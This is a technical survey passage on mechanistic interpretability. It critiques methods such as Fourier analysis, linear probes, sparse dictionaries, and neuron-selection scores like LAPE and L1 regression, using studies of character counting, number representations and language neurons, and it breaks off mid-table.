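
The within-class scatter measures how much the members of each group vary around their own average:

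*S*_W = (1/*N*) Σₙ (*e*(*n*) − μᵣ)(*e*(*n*) − μᵣ)ᵀ, where *r* is the remainder of *n*.

Fu and colleagues prove that the between-class scatter, summed over all dimensions, equals Φ/*N*, where Φ is the total Fourier power at period *T* and its fractions *T*/2, *T*/3 and so on. The power therefore depends only on the class averages. Along any one direction, the correlation ratio between the embedding and the remainder is the between-class scatter divided by the sum of the between-class and within-class scatter. The Fourier power measures the numerator of that ratio but not the within-class scatter in the denominator.

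The first part of the theorem is that if Φ is zero, all the group averages coincide and no linear probe can beat chance. This is true of probes fitted by logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used, because the best weights are then all zero, but it isn't true of every linear rule. Suppose half the even numbers are at −1, the other half at 1, and all the odd numbers at 0. Both averages are 0, but a rule that labels everything above 0.5 even and the rest odd is right 75% of the time.

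The other part states that Φ can be as large as you like while every linear probe stays close to chance. The proof gives each number a one-dimensional embedding,

*e*(*n*) = *A* · (*n* mod *T*) + *B* · ⌊*n*/*T*⌋,

where *n* mod *T* is the remainder and ⌊*n*/*T*⌋ counts the complete cycles below *n*. The value of Φ depends only on *A*. If *B* is tiny, numbers with the same remainder bunch together and a linear probe can separate the groups. If *B* is large, the numbers lie in their usual order, with last digits 0, 1, 2 and so on repeating along the line. A linear probe can cut the line into at most *T* intervals, and each long interval contains every remainder about equally often. For 1,000 numbers and *T* = 10, the best possible accuracy is 10.9%.

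Setting *A* = 1 and *B* = 10 gives the ordinary number line, *e*(*n*) = *n*. Its spectrum has some power at period 10 but no visible peak there. Replacing the second term with a large, slow wave, such as 1000 · cos(2π*n*/1000), produces a sharp peak at period 10, but a linear probe still performs close to chance. If a second dimension held the slow wave alone, the probe could subtract it and read the last digit of every number, but the height of the peak would not change.

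The LSTM had this kind of problem. Its within-class variance was more than 8,000 times as large in some directions as in others, and this variance swamped the periodic signal. Along the best direction, the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundredth of the Transformer's. Adding residual connections raised the LSTM's score at period 10 from chance to 39.

The Transformer, too, could show the peaks without readable remainders, depending on its training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random from the overall distribution of numbers, the peaks remained but the probe did no better than chance. When they moved real sequences of numbers into unrelated text, the score at period 10 dropped from 85 to 29. Number frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but readable remainders depend on the words and other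 numbers around each number.

These results undermine claims that rest on Fourier peaks alone. They weaken the case for the digit circles and the helix less, because interventions support those too. Fu and colleagues also found that linear probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. In Llama 3 8B, a probe could read the remainder for 3 as well, with a kappa of 99.8, but not for 7. In DeepSeek-V3, the kappa for 7 reached 84. A search limited to periods 2, 5 and 10 would have missed these signals for 3 and 7.

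## Counting characters: a curve, ten bumps and a nearly perfect linear probe

To write text with lines of a fixed width, a language model needs to know how many characters are in the current line, a number that, unlike the numbers in an addition problem, isn't written in the text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count.

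The model receives tokens without their lengths. To predict a line break, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In the study's main example, lines hold about 50 characters, the current line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". That word is too long for the space left, so the model should predict a line break. It should not do so if the next word were "tin", which would fit.

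To make test data, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku usually predicted the line breaks correctly.

### A probe that left little to explain

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. If counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, that R² would correspond to a typical error of about five characters. A classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts did about as well, with a root mean squared error of 5. A researcher who stopped there could easily have reported that Haiku stores the count along a line.

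The probe's score doesn't support that conclusion, because a linear probe can read a number just as well from a bank of bump-tuned units.

Gurnee and colleagues had started with probes and patching, and made little progress. They later gave three reasons. They had trained probes on quantities that mixed the character count with the line width, because they had not thought to separate the two. They had not expected to find the line width only at the line-break tokens. And they had begun with one-dimensional linear regression. A probe tests one variable the researcher chooses, at one place, and they had not yet guessed the right variables or places.

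### Ten features and a curve in six dimensions

The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with a sparse dictionary of 10 million features. They used it to draw an attribution graph, which estimates how features excite or inhibit one another on a particular prompt. In the "aluminum" example, two features active on the last word seemed to respond to position in the line, one between about 35 and 55 characters and the other between about 45 and 65.

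To find more of these, Gurnee and colleagues calculated every feature's average activity at each character count and looked for features whose averages varied a lot between counts. This score, Var(*m*(*x*)), is the numerator of the correlation ratio, so it can detect a tuning curve of any shape. They chose ten features that also had smooth tuning curves. Each feature's activity rises and then falls as the line gets longer, and for most character counts, two of them are active. Features that peak later in the line are active over a wider range of counts. The researchers compare the features to place cells.

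Ranking features by their correlation with the character count would have missed some of them. If ten equal triangular bumps evenly covered the range from 1 to 150, each overlapping its neighbours by half, a bump centred near 127 would have a correlation of about 0.5 with the count. The two nearest the middle would have correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which repeated much of the study on open models, gives this as its reason for ranking features by variance. Two of its example features, from dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, peak near characters 62 and 69 of 150-character lines, close to the middle, where a correlation score is weakest.

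Ranking by variance is limited too, because it needs texts with known counts, so the researcher must already suspect that the model counts characters. Before Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on such texts, they had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading examples didn't reveal how the features differed. T-Tech found that automatically generated descriptions of position features often sounded plausible but missed what the features tracked. The preference for smooth curves could also have kept a feature with several scattered peaks off the list of ten, even if its variance was high.

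The researchers then studied the count without the dictionary by averaging the layer 2 activations at each of the 150 counts and running PCA on the averages. Averaging first removes most of the variation unrelated to the count, which could otherwise have dominated the components. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the result stayed close to the curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

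The helix is weaker evidence of a periodic code than the digit circles that other researchers found for numbers. T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters and fitted a period of about 155 in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. PCA tends to turn any smooth curve into waves that fit the range of the data, so the helix's single turn may reflect the range of counts tested. Wrapping the texts at a different width would help settle this.

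A curve has an advantage over a line because the model repeatedly rescales its activations to a similar length, which makes it hard to keep 150 positions apart along one direction. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, whereas a curve that bends through only six keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable.

Squeezing the counts into so few dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The average activation for a count resembles those of nearby counts, points somewhat away from those of more distant counts, and resembles those of counts further away still. They reproduced the pattern by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

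### Rotating one curve against another

The model also has to compare the count with the line width, and the shape of the code matters for this comparison. Haiku represents the width on a second curve, at the line-break tokens. An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one, and it attends more to an earlier token when the inner product of the query and that token's key is larger.

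If the model stored the count *i* and the width *k* as positions on straight lines, the query would be proportional to *i*, the key to *k*, and their inner product to *i* × *k*. A 45-character line of text with 40 characters filled would then get the same score as a 90-character line with 20 filled, since both products are 1,800, although the first has 5 characters left and the second has 70.

On a circle, the head can do better. Put the count at the angle ω*i* and the width at ω*k*, and let the head rotate the count forward by ω*d*. The inner product is then

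cos(ω(*k* − *i* − *d*)),

which is largest when exactly *d* characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

A single slow circle does a poor job of separating nearby counts. If it goes round once every 155 characters and *d* is 5, the score is 1 with 5 characters left and still 0.82 with 20 left. Averaging this score with those from circles that go round two and three times as fast lowers the score at 20 to 0.31. Three circles take up six dimensions, as many as the researchers needed for the character count. Haiku's curve is close to a set of circles, though not exactly one. Waves explained at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

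Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work roughly this way and called them boundary heads. Before the rotation, a count's direction was most similar to the direction for the same line width, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In the space where one boundary head compares queries with keys, each count aligned almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

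A single boundary head leaves some distances ambiguous. One head gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Others in the same layer use different offsets, and their combined output separates all the distances. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be more.

In the first layer, the output of each important head that helps build the count lies nearly along a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs forms the curve. Anyone who studied just one of these heads could therefore have concluded that the model represents the count in one dimension. Five of these first-layer heads together predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

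A nearly linear code is enough for the final decision about whether to break the line. Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both representations curve only moderately. A flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen ordinary token 91% of the time. The model thus uses a strongly curved code for a range of 150 characters and a much straighter one for a range of about 15.

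### What happens when researchers change the count

To check that Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the subspace containing it from one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. As a control, the researchers also removed a random subspace of the same size.

They also changed the count directly. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count *c*:

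*a*′ = *a* − μ_true + μ_*c*

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, for the last two tokens. Changing the count altered whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part.

Another test altered only the text. Some counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they also attend to the marker "@@". Inserting this marker into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of 180 other character pairs had a moderate effect. The pairs that drew more of the heads' attention, many of them used in code, tended to disrupt the prediction more.

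Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. A linear probe was less accurate than in Haiku, with a best R² of 0.86 at layer 5. The average activations for each character count formed a helix-like curve, and three principal components explained 96.8% of their variance. Removing those three directions raised the typical error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect.

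The result was different when they chose the directions with probes. They trained one probe to predict the count and two more to predict its sine and cosine, which together also give a helix. Removing these three directions had little effect on lines within the range used to train the probes, though errors grew on longer lines. If they had used only the probes, they might have concluded that Llama doesn't use the helix.

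For example, suppose one unit holds the count plus an unrelated signal, and another holds only the unrelated signal. The perfect linear probe subtracts the second unit from the first. Removing the probe's direction makes the two units equal, but each now contains half the count plus the unrelated signal, so later layers may still be able to use the count. The direction that reads a variable best often differs from the direction along which the activations change most as the variable changes.

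Todd and colleagues also trained a small set of extra weights to push Llama's activations towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average miss from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training the weights to make the one-dimensional probe give the correct count instead reduced the average miss to 7.9, so a straight-line target worked almost as well as the helix.

This doesn't mean the model's code is a line. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model only reduced the miss to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes outside the directions the training targeted. The same may well be true of the straight-line target.

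### Do the bumps belong to the model or to the dictionary?

A sparse dictionary tends to tile any smooth curve with bumps, so the ten features could be a product of the method. The evidence for the curve itself is stronger because it doesn't depend on a dictionary. The ringing appears in the plain averages, and a straight line cannot produce it. As a point moves along a straight line away from a fixed point on it, the cosine similarity between the two can only fall, but in Haiku it falls and then rises again. The subspace used in the interventions also came from the averages.

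Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a curve for another variable without using a dictionary. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match the distribution. As the mean moved from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curved path. A family of linear probes, one for each mean, told the means apart with up to 99% accuracy.

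A probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 worked only on nearby pairs, which Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign of curvature. This result alone is weak evidence, because a probe with a fixed threshold would put 400 and 450 on the same side even if the means lay on a straight line.

Their interventions are more convincing. Moving the activations in a straight line from the average for 300 towards the average for 700 made the predictions much too spread out at the halfway point. Moving them along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value.

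Gurnee and colleagues' evidence for the bumps comes partly from comparing three dictionaries of different sizes. All three had features with very similar, gradually widening ranges. The researchers call this division of the curve canonical and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. They present it as evidence against Michaud and colleagues' concern that larger dictionaries will divide a curve ever more finely.

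The comparison is evidence against endless splitting, but weaker evidence that the model itself uses ten bumps. The dictionaries share a training method, so they may share its biases. In simulations by Michaud and colleagues, the tiling also stopped once the points varied in their distance from the centre, so a stable number of features can also come from the dictionary.

The features were not entirely stable either. Gurnee and colleagues show three features that cover roughly the same 20 to 45 characters. One is active at all line widths, another is more active on long lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. Bhalla and colleagues point out that one curve can have several equally valid tilings.

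T-Tech found hill-shaped features in dictionaries that other teams had trained for Llama and Gemma. In each dictionary, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line. These features are therefore unlikely to be an accident of Anthropic's dictionary, but all of these dictionaries were sparse.

The classifier with 150 outputs is a separate check because it involves no sparsity. Its outputs also have peaked tuning curves that widen as the count increases. Training rewards each output for picking out one count, so the peaks are expected. The widening and the faint extra peaks on either side are more informative because the training target doesn't require them. They support the curve and its uneven resolution, but they don't show how the model divides the curve up.

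The interventions don't settle this either, because they move the activation along the curve or remove the whole subspace. They would give the same result whether one described the curve with ten features, twenty or none.

Attention heads provide better evidence for bumps because they exist in the model before any dictionary is trained. In Haiku, each boundary head's response peaks at a different distance from the end of the line, and the peaks overlap. The researchers used the attribution graph to find the first of these heads, so the dictionary helped with the search but did not determine the shape of the heads' responses.

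Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, 2026) found similar heads in Llama 3.1 70B without using a dictionary. They asked the model for sentences of a set length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". They then patched in activations from prompts that asked for shorter sentences, and found that the model last used the requested length at layer 18. Finally, they measured how much each head in that layer wrote from the token holding the length to later tokens.

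Only three heads had outputs clearly above zero. One was most active fairly early in the sentence and then faded, another became active around the middle, and the third was strongest just before the end. This score measures the size of a head's output, so it doesn't favour bumps over ramps. The third head could still be a ramp, since the sentence stops where its activity is highest, but the early head can't be, because its activity rises and then falls.

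Llama uses the same heads when the prompt contains no explicit length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length and let it predict where a third would end. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from prompts containing shorter strings. Llama then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The heads' queries and keys lay on two curves that lined up where the current position matched the target length, much as in Haiku.

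Single neurons can also respond to position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, noticed neurons that were active only at the first few tokens of a text. To find others, they calculated the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron was active, and kept neurons scoring above 0.05. Gurnee and colleagues cite this work among earlier findings of periodic position codes, which include neurons whose activity repeatedly rises and falls through a text.

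A correlation score would probably have ranked these oscillating neurons low. If the mutual information threshold was in bits, a neuron that was always active at the same 0.6% of positions and inactive everywhere else would have barely passed. But reducing activity to on or off hides any neuron that is on at every position and varies only in strength. The oscillating neurons also track the token's position in the whole text, so they aren't evidence that Haiku has neurons tuned to the character count in a line.

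The evidence for the curve is strong, and some of the model's own heads have bump-shaped responses. The particular set of ten features is better seen as one good description of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two views of the same object and warn that describing a model only through separate features carries a "complexity tax".

### Brackets, indentation, tables and the size of numbers

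Character counting may be an unusually tidy case. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar codes in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. The quantities they tested were bracket nesting depth, Python indentation depth, a table cell's row and column, and a number's order of magnitude.

For the two Gemma models, they ranked dictionary features by the variance of their mean activity across values, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, and examined the top 20. They left out features active on 5% of tokens or fewer. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its tuning curve rose or fell more or less throughout. The table gives the counts at the layer with the most selective features.

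| Variable | Gemma 2 2B: selective | Gemma 2 2B: monotonic | Gemma 2 9B: selective | Gemma 2 9B: monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Indentation | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Table row | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Size of number | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

These labels don't cleanly separate bumps from ramps. A feature active only at depth 0 is selective, but it is also monotonic because its activity never rises with depth. The selectivity test is stricter for variables with few values. If the mean is taken over values, a feature equally active at two of the six indentation levels has a peak exactly three times its mean and fails, while one equally active at two of the 15 table rows passes easily.

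Bassi and Tomar report that bracket depth forms a one-dimensional curve tiled by features like place cells, because the first principal component explains more than 90% of the variance between the averages. But in their similarity chart for Gemma 2 2B, depth 0 stands apart while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlier can produce a dominant first component, so the result may mostly reflect the difference between being inside and outside brackets. Their probes also identified the depth correctly only 53% to 57% of the time on new data, compared with at least 99% on the training data.

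The size of a number gave the least orderly result. Linear probes predicted it moderately well, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new data. But the averages needed four or five components to explain 90% of the variance and followed no clear order, and the features had erratic tuning curves.

The lack of monotonic features would not be a problem in itself, since the middle features of a well-tiled curve aren't monotonic either. The erratic curves are more of a problem, though the researchers may have plotted the features against the wrong variable. A feature that responds to a number's last digit, for example, would look irregular when plotted against its power of ten. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they mixed the character count with the line width.

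Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when a model can work out the variable from the token itself, as they say it can for bracket depth and table columns. That explanation is doubtful, because the same bracket can occur at any depth and the same separator in any column. The model has to use earlier tokens in both cases, as it does when it counts characters.

They also looked for heads that rearrange the averages, scoring each head by how much it changed the distances between them. In Qwen3 4B, the scores for both indentation and number size were far higher than in the Gemma models. The heads that rearranged indentation most kept the levels mostly in order, but the heads that rearranged number size most did not. So a high score isn't enough to show that a head is making a useful comparison. No ready-made dictionary existed for Qwen, so the strongest rearrangement and the tiling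 by features were found in different models.

Their ablation supports a weaker conclusion than the ones in the line-breaking studies. They replaced a token's coordinates along the top three principal components with those of a token that had a different value, then measured how much a probe's accuracy fell. For indentation in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell from 93% to 43%, while changing three random directions made almost no difference. This confirms that the probe depends on those components. But the researchers never checked whether the model's output changed, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

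The random control is also easy to beat, because three random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions carry very little of any signal. The probe for number size in Gemma 2 9B was already worse than guessing the average before the ablation, with an R² of −2.92, so its further decline is hard to interpret.

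## Neurons chosen because they fire more for a concept

A character count runs from low to high, so researchers can plot a neuron's activity against it and look at the shape of the curve. Many other concepts, such as French text or business news, are either present or absent. For these, researchers usually assume that a neuron represents a concept if it is more active when the concept is present, and that higher activity means more of the concept.

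Several common methods assume that a neuron fires more when the concept it represents is present. Researchers guess what a neuron responds to by reading its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it is most active. Ranking neurons by mean difference or positive correlation also favours those that are more active when the concept is present. These methods can miss a neuron whose activation drops or settles at a middle level for a concept.

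### Two scores for language neurons

Neurons that respond to particular languages are a good test case because text is easy to label by language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It counts a neuron as active on a token if its activation is above zero. If *p*ₖ is the share of tokens in language *k* on which the neuron is active, then

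LAPE = −Σ *q*ₖ log *q*ₖ, where *q*ₖ = *p*ₖ / Σ *p*ⱼ.

The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the total. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they were active often enough in at least one language. For the largest Llama 2 model, they had to be active on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on such thresholds. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE to sparse autoencoder features as well as neurons.

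In the largest Llama 2 model, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language neurons. Setting the Chinese ones to zero lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while setting random neurons to zero lowered it only to 4.18. Tang and colleagues used LAPE and found just 836 English neurons, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages. They guessed that English needs fewer neurons because it dominates the model's training text.

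The formula may be another reason. With seven languages, a neuron that fires on every English token and no others has an entropy of 0, the minimum. A neuron that is silent on English and fires on every other token has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, which is close to the maximum of 2.81 bits for neurons that fire equally often in all seven languages. Both neurons separate English from the other languages perfectly, but LAPE would select only the first.

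Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, used average precision instead. For each neuron, they sorted 3,000 texts in six languages by the neuron's average activity, from highest to lowest. To score the neuron for French, they went down the list, noted at each French text what share of the texts so far were French, and averaged those shares. The score is 1 if all 500 French texts come first, about 0.17 if the order is random, and about 0.09 if the French texts all come last.

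Kojima and colleagues adapted a method that kept only the neurons with the highest scores. They added the 1,000 with the lowest scores, which are the least active for the language. They then fixed the chosen neurons at their typical values for that language and let the model write freely. In one version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, the share of texts in the intended language averaged 12% before any change and rose to 55% with the top 1,000 neurons, 60% with the bottom 1,000 and 93% with both. Some of the last gain may come from changing twice as many neurons.

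Fixing the bottom neurons for Chinese raised the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 89%, whereas fixing the top neurons lowered it to 1%. A researcher who looked only at the top neurons might have concluded that single neurons have little control over whether BLOOM writes in Chinese.

Even the two lists together miss neurons that respond at a middle level. If all 500 French texts sit exactly in the middle of the sorted list, the neuron separates French perfectly, but its average precision is about 0.16, almost the same as for a random order.

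### Neurons that are quiet for English

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole range of a neuron's activity in each language. For languages *k* and *k*′, it measures how much the two distributions of activity overlap:

*S*(*k*, *k*′) = ∫ min(*p*ₖ(*v*), *p*ₖ′(*v*)) d*v*,

where *p*ₖ(*v*) is the density of activation value *v* in language *k*. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It keeps the neuron if that overlap is low enough and labels it with the languages in the smaller group.

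The method finds neurons with four patterns of activity:

- The neuron is positive for one language and negative for the rest.
- The neuron is negative for one language and positive for the rest.
- The neuron is positive for every language, but at a different level for one.
- The neuron is negative for every language, but at a different level for one.

LAPE is suited only to the first. In three models, between 63% and 72% of the English neurons had a negative average activation on English text, compared with at most 9% of the neurons for any other language on text in that language.

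"Negative" here mostly means "nearly off", because SiLU, the activation function in these models, never goes below about −0.28. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 188 English neurons averaged 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the other languages. Most are labeled English only because the method labels neurons after the smaller group, and "non-English neurons" might describe them better.

The researchers then tried to switch the language of the model's output. They set neurons for the original language to their average value over the other languages, and neurons for the new language to their average value on that language. The table shows how often the output was in the intended language for each set of English neurons they used.

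| English neurons changed | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE's 61 neurons | 1% | 97% |
| 68 neurons with a positive average on English | 15% | 96% |
| Top 68 neurons with a negative average on English | 76% | 43% |
| All neurons with a negative average on English | 75% | 71% |

The positive neurons switched the output into English but rarely out of it. Switching out of English worked 39% of the time for Chinese, 49% for Japanese, and never for the other four languages. The matched set of 68 negative neurons was much better at switching away from English, so the number of neurons doesn't explain the difference.

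The researchers conclude that the negative neurons form a separate circuit for leaving English. A simpler reading is that turning neurons on works better than turning them off. Setting the positive neurons to their English average turns them on, and so does setting the negative neurons to their average over the other languages. In both directions, turning off the other set was less effective.

Low activity also makes these neurons hard to detect by setting them to zero. Doing this to all 188 English neurons raised the model's loss on English by only 0.011, since most were already close to zero. Replacing their activity with their average over the other languages raised the loss by 1.47, which means the probability of the correct next token fell to about 23% of its previous value (as a geometric mean).

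A large change to any neuron might do damage, and this method selects neurons whose activity differs widely between languages. As a control, the researchers shifted the activity of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, which did only about 1% as much damage as shifting the selected neurons.

LAPE and the new method chose mostly different neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected 4,587 language-specific neurons and the new method selected 2,972, with only 989 in common. The neurons that only the new method found were fewer than those that only LAPE found, but replacing their activity did nearly three times as much damage to the target language. Still, the new method also found fewer neurons for English than for most other languages, so Tang and colleagues may be partly right about why English has so few.

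Searching for neurons specific to one language can miss neurons that several languages share. The new method found 27 neurons specific to Chinese, and replacing their activity had almost no effect. But it found 232 that separated Chinese and Japanese from the other five languages, and replacing their activity raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24. LAPE, by contrast, can count a neuron that several languages share as specific to each of them, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025).

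Counting a neuron as "on" when its activation is positive is also partly a convention. In these models, a neuron's output is its activation multiplied by a second number that can have either sign, and the product is positive about half the time in every layer. When the researchers selected neurons by this product, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages fell from 23 to 4.5 for LAPE, but only from 274 to 194 for the new method.

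### The correlation ratio and transfer neurons

The correlation ratio also does not depend on the direction of a response. It is 1 both for a neuron that is on only for Japanese and for one that is off only for Japanese.

In the earlier layers of Llama 3 8B, Tezuka and Inoue found transfer neurons that move sentence representations towards a shared, English-centred region. Most of these neurons had low ratios. A second group, in the last 12 layers, moves representations from there towards the region for a particular language. The ratio for the top 100 neurons in this group ranged from 0.19 for Italian to 0.40 for Japanese. Tezuka and Inoue suggest that earlier searches for language neurons found part of the second group and missed most of the first.

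Their two-group labels lower the score of a neuron that responds to both Japanese and Korean. With five equally common languages, its ratio for Japanese would be 0.375, compared with 1 if each language had its own label. The ratio can even be 0 for a neuron that is more active for Japanese than for two of the other languages and less active than for the other two. The overlap method would detect both neurons.

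### Different concepts at different levels of activity

Intermediate activity can be informative even in a simple code. The hypothetical unit R from the earlier example rises steadily from 0 at *x* = 1 to 1 at *x* = 9, so an activity of 0.5 means that *x* is exactly 5. Someone who looked only at R's top examples would see only 9s and might call it a detector for 9s.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, noted that methods for labelling neurons in image models used only the top 0.5% of activations. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched the parts of the images where its activation fell in that range. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another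 responded to streets in more specific settings as its activation rose.

When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts within at least one of five activation ranges. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found this in 31% of neurons. Much of the increase could come from checking five ranges instead of one. If each neuron had an independent 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts in each range, 84% of neurons would do so in at least one.

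Some ranges probably have no particular meaning. In a network whose activations could not be negative, 93% of the lowest ranges got generic labels such as "black or blue or grey", like those the procedure gives to untrained networks. In a network that allowed negative activations, generic labels were most common in the middle range, around zero, where they made up 95% of labels, compared with 5% in both the most negative and the most positive range. Strongly negative activity was therefore about as specific as strongly positive activity, but top examples show only the positive end.

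In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons in a small language model by the absolute value of their correlation with the model's loss on multiple-choice arithmetic. The ten questions with the lowest activity for one selected neuron were all multiplications that could be answered with a shortcut, checking only the last digit. For example, 56,510 × 52,373 must end in 0. The neuron's top examples would not have shown this pattern. The researchers didn't change the neuron's activity, so they don't know whether the model uses it to take the shortcut.

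In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts at middle levels of activation. They define a neuron as one component of a layer's hidden state, the list of numbers the layer passes on. One neuron in Llama 3.2 3B mostly tracked science and technology in news stories. Stories that activated it near its average for that topic were about microprocessors. Near the upper end of the range, stories mixed technology with business, such as a pricing plan for Wi-Fi hotspots. Near the lower end, they were closer to sport and world news. Looking only at the top examples would have made the neuron seem more about business than it is.

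To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues set a neuron to zero only when its activity fell within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for a topic, and compared this with always setting it to zero. On the news stories, both methods cut accuracy on the target topic by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points with the range method and by 66 when neurons were always set to zero.

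This is weaker evidence for separate ranges than it seems, because the range method changes fewer activations and so should do less damage whether or not the ranges are meaningful. A better control would zero the same number of activations, chosen without regard to topic. The 48-point loss also suggests that the ranges overlap considerably. If two topics have equally wide, bell-shaped distributions with averages two standard deviations apart, the range for one includes about 69% of the activations for the other.

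Neurons with clear top examples may also be unrepresentative. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that recur across separately trained models. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart by Pearson correlation, and illustrated the matches with top examples. This matching requires no named concept. Larger models had more matched neurons, and these were more selective, while the rest stayed less selective.

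The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about 60%. Examples from matched neurons would therefore represent a smaller part of larger models.

### Neurons chosen by sparse regression

Another approach is to train one regression on all the neurons and keep those with nonzero weights. The weights can be negative, so the regression can also select neurons that fire less for the concept. To get a short list, researchers add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to exactly zero.

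The L1 penalty makes the choice between strongly correlated neurons arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity and their weights must add up to 1. Giving all the weight to either one, or half to each, produces the same prediction and the same L1 penalty. When real neurons are nearly identical, which one the regression keeps depends on chance variation in the training data. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is lowest when both get half.

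Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate (state something plausible but false). They also found that changing these neurons affects over-compliance, and that the neurons already predict hallucinations in the base model, before it is trained to be an assistant.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always got right or always got wrong. The L1 regression then selected between two and ten of the 348,160 neurons, depending on the model, dataset and run.

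The table shows how stable the choice of neurons was in Gemma. Bootstrap agreement measures how much the selected neurons overlap when the regression is repeated on random resamples of the data. It is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Questions | Neurons chosen | Strongly correlated with an unchosen neuron | Bootstrap agreement | Also among the top L2 neurons |
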